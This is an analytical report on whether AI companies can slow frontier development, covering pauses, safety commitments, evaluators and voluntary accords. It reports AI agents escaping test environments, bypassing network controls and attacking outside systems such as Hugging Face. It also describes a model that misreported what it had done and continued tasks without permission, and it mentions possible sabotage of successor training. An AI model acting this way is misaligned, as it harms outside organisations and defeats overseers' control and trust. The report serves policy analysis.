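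OpenAI's board is under a stricter rule. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. If a training pause counts as such a question, the directors would not be allowed to consider the lost revenue.

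So all three companies have legal room to slow down. The financial pressure comes from investors, who don't have to sue a company to refuse it more money.

### OpenAI's pauses and its scrapped release

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that thousands of its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and that hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18. The post refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research," but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued.

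OpenAI tightened security in August, but on September 20 an agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since the August changes. OpenAI first stopped the affected training run. It later extended the stop to all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

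Three days after OpenAI made the second pause public, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it continued tasks without asking permission. In a statement quoted by Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

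| When | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| July to August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
| September to October | All training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | At most 33 days |
| September 28 | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 |

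The length of the second pause is uncertain. The 33 days run from the escape to October 23, when OpenAI said it had resumed training with internet access barred, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The wider stop began some time after the escape, and training may have restarted before the announcement.

**The first pause did no visible commercial damage.** OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and its revenue was almost 50 percent higher in the third quarter than in the second. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026), from a data vendor, estimates that annualized revenue rose 13.4 percent in the four weeks to September 24.

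OpenAI's growth nearly stopped after the second pause. TickerTrends estimates that its annualized revenue rose only 1.9 percent between October 2 and November 25. The timing suggests that the pause hurt sales, but new competition and weaker demand may also have contributed. Opus 5.5 came out around September 22, before OpenAI announced the pause, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that AI spending by Ramp's business customers rose just 1.65 percent in October. Weak demand can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's annualized revenue grew 14 percent that month.

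The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources at least partly blame GPT-6.2's poor reception. Early testers complained about the model, and one who "genuinely hated" parts of it recommended Opus 5.5 for coding instead. But GPT-6.2 came out on November 17, so it can't explain a weak October.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 may explain some of OpenAI's revenue shortfall. OpenAI's plan implied growth of about 12 percent a month, which would have taken annualized revenue to about $63 billion by the end of November, $13 billion more than the actual figure. GPT-6.2 arrived between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1's planned launch. If the delay pushed back all of OpenAI's growth by the same amount, it would account for roughly 30 to 80 percent of the shortfall. The share is lower if some of that growth didn't depend on a new model. Any revenue lost to the delay is a cost of caution, but not of the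 training pause, because OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 for its behavior in tests.

The effects of the pauses are also hard to separate from those of the incidents that caused them, since an escape can frighten customers and tie up engineers even if training never stops. July is the best guide, because its escape was far worse than September's and sales still grew quickly afterwards. Customers didn't leave in the first days of the second pause either. TickerTrends estimates that annualized revenue rose another 9 percent between September 24 and October 2, while the news of the pause and the scrapped release was coming out. Customers probably cared less about the escapes than about which company had the best and cheapest model that month.

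OpenAI's rank hardly fell. In September, GPT-6 Astra had tied with Anthropic's best model on Artificial Analysis's general test. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Fable 5.2 or just behind it, depending on the ranking. The pause also didn't stop OpenAI's research as a whole. In the four weeks from the day after the escape to October 18, the company ran 1.68 times as many experiments per active experimenter as in the previous year's baseline.

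OpenAI said on November 30, according to Huxiu, that the September pause had done real harm to its competitive position. The company may know of losses that outsiders can't see. It also has a reason to stress them, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, has been telling White House officials that the whole industry needs to slow down, and harm from pausing alone supports that argument. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, so the harm may recur.

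### The case for rivalry

Competition has benefits that a slowdown could put at risk. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reported remarks made in March 2026 by Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council. Baasch said that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and added, "Every week you see one lab's model leapfrogging the other in some benchmark." He was telling antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening, but the argument extends to the national lead. Companies that fear being overtaken work harder. On this view, the United States is ahead because its companies have had to outdo one another, and the same pressure stops a company from spending the lead.

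Events in the autumn of 2026 support part of this. Between September 3 and November 18, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least six new models, some of them far cheaper than the rival models they matched or challenged. When OpenAI ran into trouble, Anthropic and Google kept advancing the American frontier, which a single national champion could not have done. That is a strong reason for anyone worried mainly about China to want several companies.

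The American lead may owe more to an advantage in computing power than to rivalry between companies. China also has several competing developers, and they are still months behind. Companies that all slowed down under the same conditions could still compete over price, reliability and products. The risk is that they get comfortable with a joint slowdown and don't try as hard even after the reason for it has gone.

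### Could a steadier pace pay for itself?

A company may also lose less by slowing down than it seems, because, as Parrack argues, rushing causes delays too. Parrack's version of pacing caps only research and development, so the company keeps selling its existing models. Its revenue would suffer only as those models aged.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the AI systems it monitors. If that applied to all of its research, the same chips would do 83 percent as much work. By the square-root rule used earlier, research would run at about 91 percent of its former speed, losing about a month of progress a year. The two pauses together lasted between two and seven weeks. By this rough estimate, OpenAI loses similar amounts of time to prevention and to accidents, even before counting a model that it built and couldn't sell.

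The comparison favors precautions such as monitoring and secure test environments, if they work. OpenAI's August safeguards didn't prevent the September escape, so it paid for the safeguards and then for the pause. The argument is weaker for a company that decides not to build a stronger model, because it may avoid accidents but its rivals will have something better to sell.

Accidents can also harm people outside the company that causes them. OpenAI has warned more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which got into a Medicare statistics portal in Australia and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. Much of the harm fell on these outsiders rather than on OpenAI. Even if a steadier pace would save money overall, a company that counts only its own losses can still gain by rushing.

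## Can one company hold back alone and bring others along?

AI companies have promised to stop or slow down in some circumstances, even though a company that does so alone may put itself at a disadvantage. Such a promise can bind a company before it is tempted to rush, and it can set an example that rivals feel pressure to follow.

### What the companies promised

OpenAI made the boldest promise in its 2018 Charter, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

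OpenAI would help by keeping this promise in a way that a runner-up doesn't by pausing temporarily. Suppose the leading company is one month ahead of OpenAI and four months ahead of the next American developer. If OpenAI steps aside for good, the leading company's margin over its domestic rivals grows from one month to four, and it can spend all four on safety before anyone overtakes it.

But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI for it to step aside. When two companies are level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in November 2026, each can also deny that the other is about to reach AGI first. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the Charter's clause on stepping aside as a check on the company's incentives. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 don't mention stepping aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding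 principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, though the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its own safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic kept the commitment when it revised the policy in October 2024, but dropped it when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI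 safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally." It makes three narrower promises that depend on its competitors:

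| What Anthropic would need good evidence of | What it would then do |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay until it can |
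| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing risks that other developers already create, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve.

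A year earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted clauses that tied some of their safeguards to what rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little for society if only one company adopts them. Google DeepMind wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

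### Why conditional promises can leave everyone racing

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The pause arithmetic supports part of this, since a leader that pauses alone delays the frontier by no more than its domestic margin. The first promise in the table fits that limit, because Anthropic would pause only until its domestic margin ran out. With a four-month margin that could be worth a lot, but in November 2026 the public margin was close to zero.

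The second promise depends on every serious competitor. Suppose there are four companies, and each thinks that each of the other three is 80 percent likely to be careful. If the three decisions are independent, the chance that all three are careful is only 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In the version of the game with a shared loss, a company needed to be more than 67 percent confident in its rival before pacing made sense. By that standard, a company would pace with one such rival but not with three, so all four would race even though each thought any given rival would probably be careful. The 67 percent comes from a two-company game with invented payoffs, but needing every company to be careful is a real difficulty.

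The other difficulty is evidence, since Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. A company that can't tell whether its rivals are being careful has no duty to delay under the second promise, and its rivals may be equally unsure about it. OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction, because one careless developer lets OpenAI loosen its own rules, as long as they stay stricter than that developer's.

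An unconditional promise would work better if the companies are in a stag hunt, where a firm promise from one brings the other along. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other company could easily exploit that promise. Anthropic's reasoning assumes something like a prisoner's dilemma. If that assumption is wrong, Anthropic removed a reason for its rivals to slow down when it dropped its pledge.

Dropping the pledge also made later promises harder to believe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asked, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" GovAI, a research group on AI governance, described its first reaction as "rather negative" in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, and that the new policy added regular public reports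 on the overall risk of its models.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that a company can improve its rivals' behavior by example. In his November 30 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains how this "race to the top" works. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. "Almost without fail," he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

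In the prisoner's dilemma, a big enough reward for pacing would work like the penalty for racing described earlier. The reward doesn't have to last. It ends once both companies adopt the practice and neither stands out for it, but a company that then dropped the practice would lose recruits.

The theory therefore predicts that cheap practices will spread more easily than expensive ones. A company can publish a safety policy or give some evaluators access for a small fraction of what it spends on training. Declining to train a stronger model could cost it far more than a few good recruits are worth. Amodei's evidence is his own account of hiring, and he gives no figures for how often rivals changed their practices.

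Amodei concedes that the method works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence. Encouraging both is not worthwhile if even the best available practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, especially since Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

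Safety frameworks spread quickly. OpenAI published its first version in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By December 2025, METR was updating a comparison of the elements that companies' policies shared. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. But a practice that most companies already follow is easier to write into law, so even weak frameworks may help later.

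The demanding part of Anthropic's framework, its unconditional pledge, fared worse. In 2025 its rivals reserved the right to adjust to one another, and in 2026 Anthropic gave up the pledge. The companies converged on this point because Anthropic moved toward the others.

Embedded evaluators are a newer test of whether one company can bring others along. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay that also called for industry-wide pacing, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving these evaluators employee-like access whether or not any other company did. Altman said within a day that OpenAI would do the same, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Anthropic offered the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings.

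Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is paying the firm that checks on it, though Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). In October, Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

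OpenAI announced its program on November 16, two months after Altman's pledge. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of one safety research group said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

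The visits are also short. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce is staying six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused, and OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it looks bad. Mowshowitz calls the assessors good choices but concludes that the program falls short of the pledge.

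OpenAI copied the promise in a day and a weaker version of the practice in two months. Other pressures may also have contributed, since OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside evaluation.

### What the evaluators can check

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic was less sure in its private report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Using figures from that report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Most of the METR staff assessing Anthropic judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

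A twofold speed-up from AI help does not necessarily meet the threshold for a highly capable model. Anthropic clarified in July that it counts a doubling only if overall progress has accelerated. If AI help only offset a slowdown elsewhere, the model would not meet the threshold, and the promises to delay would not apply.

The public can't check METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason in a race, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But readers have to trust METR, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that they shouldn't. Gyges points to close social ties between METR and AI company staff, METR's shortage of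 staff, and access that Anthropic can withdraw at any time.

Evaluators could provide the evidence that conditional promises lack, though they don't slow companies down by themselves. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could tell each company whether the other was keeping a promise without revealing how the other's models work. Both companies would have to allow this and give METR broad enough access. The first phase of METR's alignment work at OpenAI covers a single large training run, which isn't enough to tell how fast the company as a whole is moving.

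### Delaying a release and delaying development

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected organizations that could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. This decision restricted sales and gave defenders a head start on attackers. It is hard to interpret as a test of the race to the top, because a rival could copy it only once it had a similarly dangerous model. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September looks similar, but OpenAI had its own reasons.

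A company that withholds a model can still use it internally. If the model makes research 10 percent faster, three months of internal use gives the company about nine extra days of progress. Withholding the model also keeps rivals from distilling it, so a company that delays only its releases may widen its lead while appearing to hold back.

Delaying a release also does not remove the danger inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that some of the most severe risks can arise in internal use, often long before release. A misbehaving model might, for example, sabotage the training of its successor. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during development, so a check just before release would have come too late.

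Amodei's November essay goes further than a delayed release. The steps it announced are voluntary experiments, and three of them hold back different things:

| Anthropic's step | What it holds back | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in general release, until its safeguards against misuse improve | Public use of new frontier models | Training and internal use |
| Wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model in research to make future models more capable | Safety and security work with the new model, and other research with older models |
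| Delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model | The model's first and broadest stage of training, from November to January | Research and further training on existing models |

*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic has pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Amodei says that no incident prompted the training delay, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's two pauses.

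The 14-day wait will slow Anthropic's research only slightly. If AI roughly doubles the pace of that research, two weeks without any AI help would set it back one week. Anthropic is giving up only its newest model, so the delay should be less than a week per model unless that model is much better at research than today's models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which by the same reasoning would set research back at most 30 to 45 days.

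Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if nothing happened during the waits, six generations of models would gain humanity only 84 days. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do, and should use the decision to raise the alarm. The size of a company's lead over its American rivals doesn't settle that argument, because a company that stopped might delay the frontier very little and still change what governments and the public were willing to do. Nobody has tried it, so the size of that effect is unknown.

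The pretraining delay is the bigger sacrifice. Amodei notes that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because OpenAI is level with Anthropic, the delay could put Anthropic behind without slowing the frontier at all. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a longer pause.

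It is also a better test of the race to the top than frameworks or evaluators, because a rival would have to sacrifice more to match it. By December 5 the other companies had had less than a week to respond. If one of them now postpones a training run without being forced to by an accident, Amodei's theory will have passed a much harder test than any so far.

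## What have industry bodies and voluntary commitments achieved?

A company that holds back alone has to hope that its rivals will follow. Companies can address this problem by making commitments together, as the leading American developers have done since 2023 through their own industry association and in documents they signed with governments.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, the association identifies good safety practices, advances safety research and helps companies, governments and academics share information. It concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks and does not lobby. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director,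 Chris Meserole.

The Forum publishes issue briefs and technical reports, some of them on how to put a safety framework into practice. It also runs the AI Safety Fund, which started in 2023 with more than $10 million for outside research.

The Frontier Model Forum's most practical achievement is an information-sharing agreement, which all its members signed in March 2025. *FMF Information Sharing* explains that the agreement covers ways of defeating a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help make weapons or to act autonomously. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared such information, including collections of *jailbreaks* (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and that the Forum had used it to write guidance on handling biology and hacking questions that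 could serve good or bad ends. The update gave no figures for how much members share, and no example of a model that a company delayed or changed as a result.

Companies have good reasons to share this kind of information. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a warning is useful to rivals, and the sender gives up little by sharing it. A member could accept warnings without sending any, but it would gain little from withholding its own, and the others could stop sharing with it.

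Information about capabilities of concern is harder to share, because a company that tells its rivals what an unreleased model can do also tells them how far ahead it is. Sharing also carries some legal risk. The Forum says its system ensures compliance with antitrust law, but *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to stop that law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

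The Frontier Model Forum has no visible power to make a member slow down. Its *Membership* criteria, as they stood in 2024, require each company to have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment." The company runs the reviews and decides what to do about the results. Because the requirement concerns deployment, a company could meet it without ever pausing training. The criteria mention no inspections or fines. The Forum could presumably expel a member, but the member would lose little revenue, and the others would lose its warnings about threats. In deciding whether to expel a member, the companies on the board would also be deciding how strictly to treat themselves.

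### Three sets of joint promises

Companies have also made safety promises to governments. The table compares three of the main sets.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | 16 companies at first and 20 later, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with President Trump |
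| **Main duties** | Eight commitments, including safety tests, protection of model weights and public reporting | Publish a safety framework and set thresholds for intolerable risk | Four layers of controls and audits |
| **Who checks** | Nobody | Nobody, though companies should explain any role they give to outsiders | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company |
| **Penalty for a breach** | None | None | None |
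| **Limit on pace** | None | No development or deployment if the company can't keep risks below its thresholds | None |

Only the Seoul commitments, made at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024, include anything like a duty to stop. The companies that signed agreed that, in the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't reduce its risks enough. Unusually, the signatories included Chinese developers, though not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

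But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can choose high ones or revise them when a model gets close. Anthropic had made an unconditional pledge to pause, similar to the Seoul promise, and dropped it in February 2026 without needing anyone's permission.

The companies were also supposed to publish their frameworks by February 2025. METR's December 2025 comparison covered 12 published frameworks, so eight of the 20 signatories had apparently not published one ten months after the deadline. Most of the leading American companies were among the 12. The commitments therefore helped make safety frameworks normal among frontier companies, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had introduced theirs before the summit.

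No one had the authority to settle a 2025 dispute over whether Google had broken the Seoul commitments, so the company risked only bad publicity. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March of that year but published details of its safety tests only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the commitments. The company maintained that it was keeping them.

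### How well did companies keep the 2023 promises?

The most detailed evidence concerns the 2023 White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. The team then searched for material the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

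The companies scored an average of 53 percent on their voluntary commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which signed at least ten months after the others, came last with 13 percent.

Companies kept some promises much better than others. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Theft of model weights would shrink the national lead, yet the average score for protecting them was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

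A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because the researchers gave no credit for anything kept secret, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their weights. Companies also got credit for useful steps even when other things they did worked against the same commitment, so a high score can overstate compliance. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI's 83 percent therefore measures documented good practice, some of which OpenAI might have adopted anyway.

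The six Forum members took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the other ten companies. Membership itself explains part of that gap, because companies could earn a point for sharing information about risks largely by belonging to the Forum, but that point was one of 30, or about three percentage points. A more likely explanation is that the Forum admits only companies that already have documented safety practices.

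Joining the commitments early made less difference than it first seems. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. However, six of the first seven were Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, lower than the September group's average. (Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024.)

Companies have since made some progress. The Forum's information-sharing agreement came three months after the study's cutoff, so its members would probably score higher on that commitment today. But the government never added a way to monitor compliance, and it has become more secretive in some respects. Outsiders can't score companies on promises that aren't public. In August 2026, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about its approach to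 frontier models, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it kept the rules themselves private.

### The accord of September 2026

By September 2026, Amodei and Altman were both calling for slower development, and several companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was the best known case. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump invited the companies to the White House, and on September 29 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.)

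Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. **Internal checking.** The company gives a team the power to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
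3. **Outside auditors.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight.** A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The controls apply during training and not just at release, so they cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

Internal checking depends on whether executives listen. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Since 2024, OpenAI's board had also had a safety committee that could hold back a release, but this did not prevent the escapes. However, a committee can act only on what it learns in time.

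Outside auditing could change more, but OpenAI had already promised part of it. A week before the signing, it said it would let outside groups assess its models during training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Under the accord, companies can apparently choose their own auditors and don't have to publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A company could therefore comply by hiring a lenient auditor.

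The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. It sets no level of capability at which work must stop and no waiting period between models. A company that finds a problem has to fix it promptly, and it might need to pause to do so. But the company decides what counts as a problem, and it can keep training while it looks for a solution. OpenAI signed days after pausing its most capable models, but the accord would not have required that pause.

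The accord also makes "every company" responsible for "developing its own technology safely." It does not address the case where each company would like to slow down, but only if the others do. In this respect the 2026 accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments, even though its signatories include the leading American developers and their main chip supplier, whose cooperation a domestic slowdown would need.

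Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, although its signatories accept that it may make sense to turn its provisions into law over time. Amodei called it "a start." David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as closer to complete and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. These meetings might eventually lead to a limit on pace, but any company could reject it without breaking the accord. Companies continue to make new pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles in early December, ten guidelines for responsible AI that grew out of a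 meeting with King Charles III.

### A lesson from the chemical industry

AI companies' voluntary commitments are too new to be judged over a decade, but the chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later introduced Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on pollution, safe production and emergency planning. In its early years, the program had no compulsory outside checks and no effective penalties.

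Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data on toxic emissions from the plants of more than a thousand companies between 1987 and 1996. Larger plants tend to pollute more, and some kinds of chemical production are dirtier than others, so King and Lenox estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared members with nonmembers.

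Members improved no faster than nonmembers and, if anything, more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and type were more likely to join, which suggests that some of them wanted the program's good name. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that from 1988 to 2001, members' plants emitted about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have outside the program. The association eventually required outside certification.

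The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is an imperfect comparison for AI. It had well over a hundred member companies, so a careless one could go unnoticed. Only a handful of companies train frontier models in the United States, and they watch one another closely. The Forum's members also scored better than other companies on the 2023 commitments, whereas Responsible Care attracted heavy polluters. However, that score measures published evidence, and a chemical company with good publicity materials could have done well on a similar test even if it polluted heavily.

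Other differences make self-regulation harder in AI. A chemical company that spent money on cleaner production earned a little less that year, but it didn't risk falling a generation behind its competitors in a couple of months. The law also made chemical companies report their emissions whether or not they joined Responsible Care, which allowed King and Lenox to find out that the program wasn't working. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what AI companies chose to publish, so outsiders might not be able to tell if voluntary AI commitments failed in the same way.

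### What a stronger body could add

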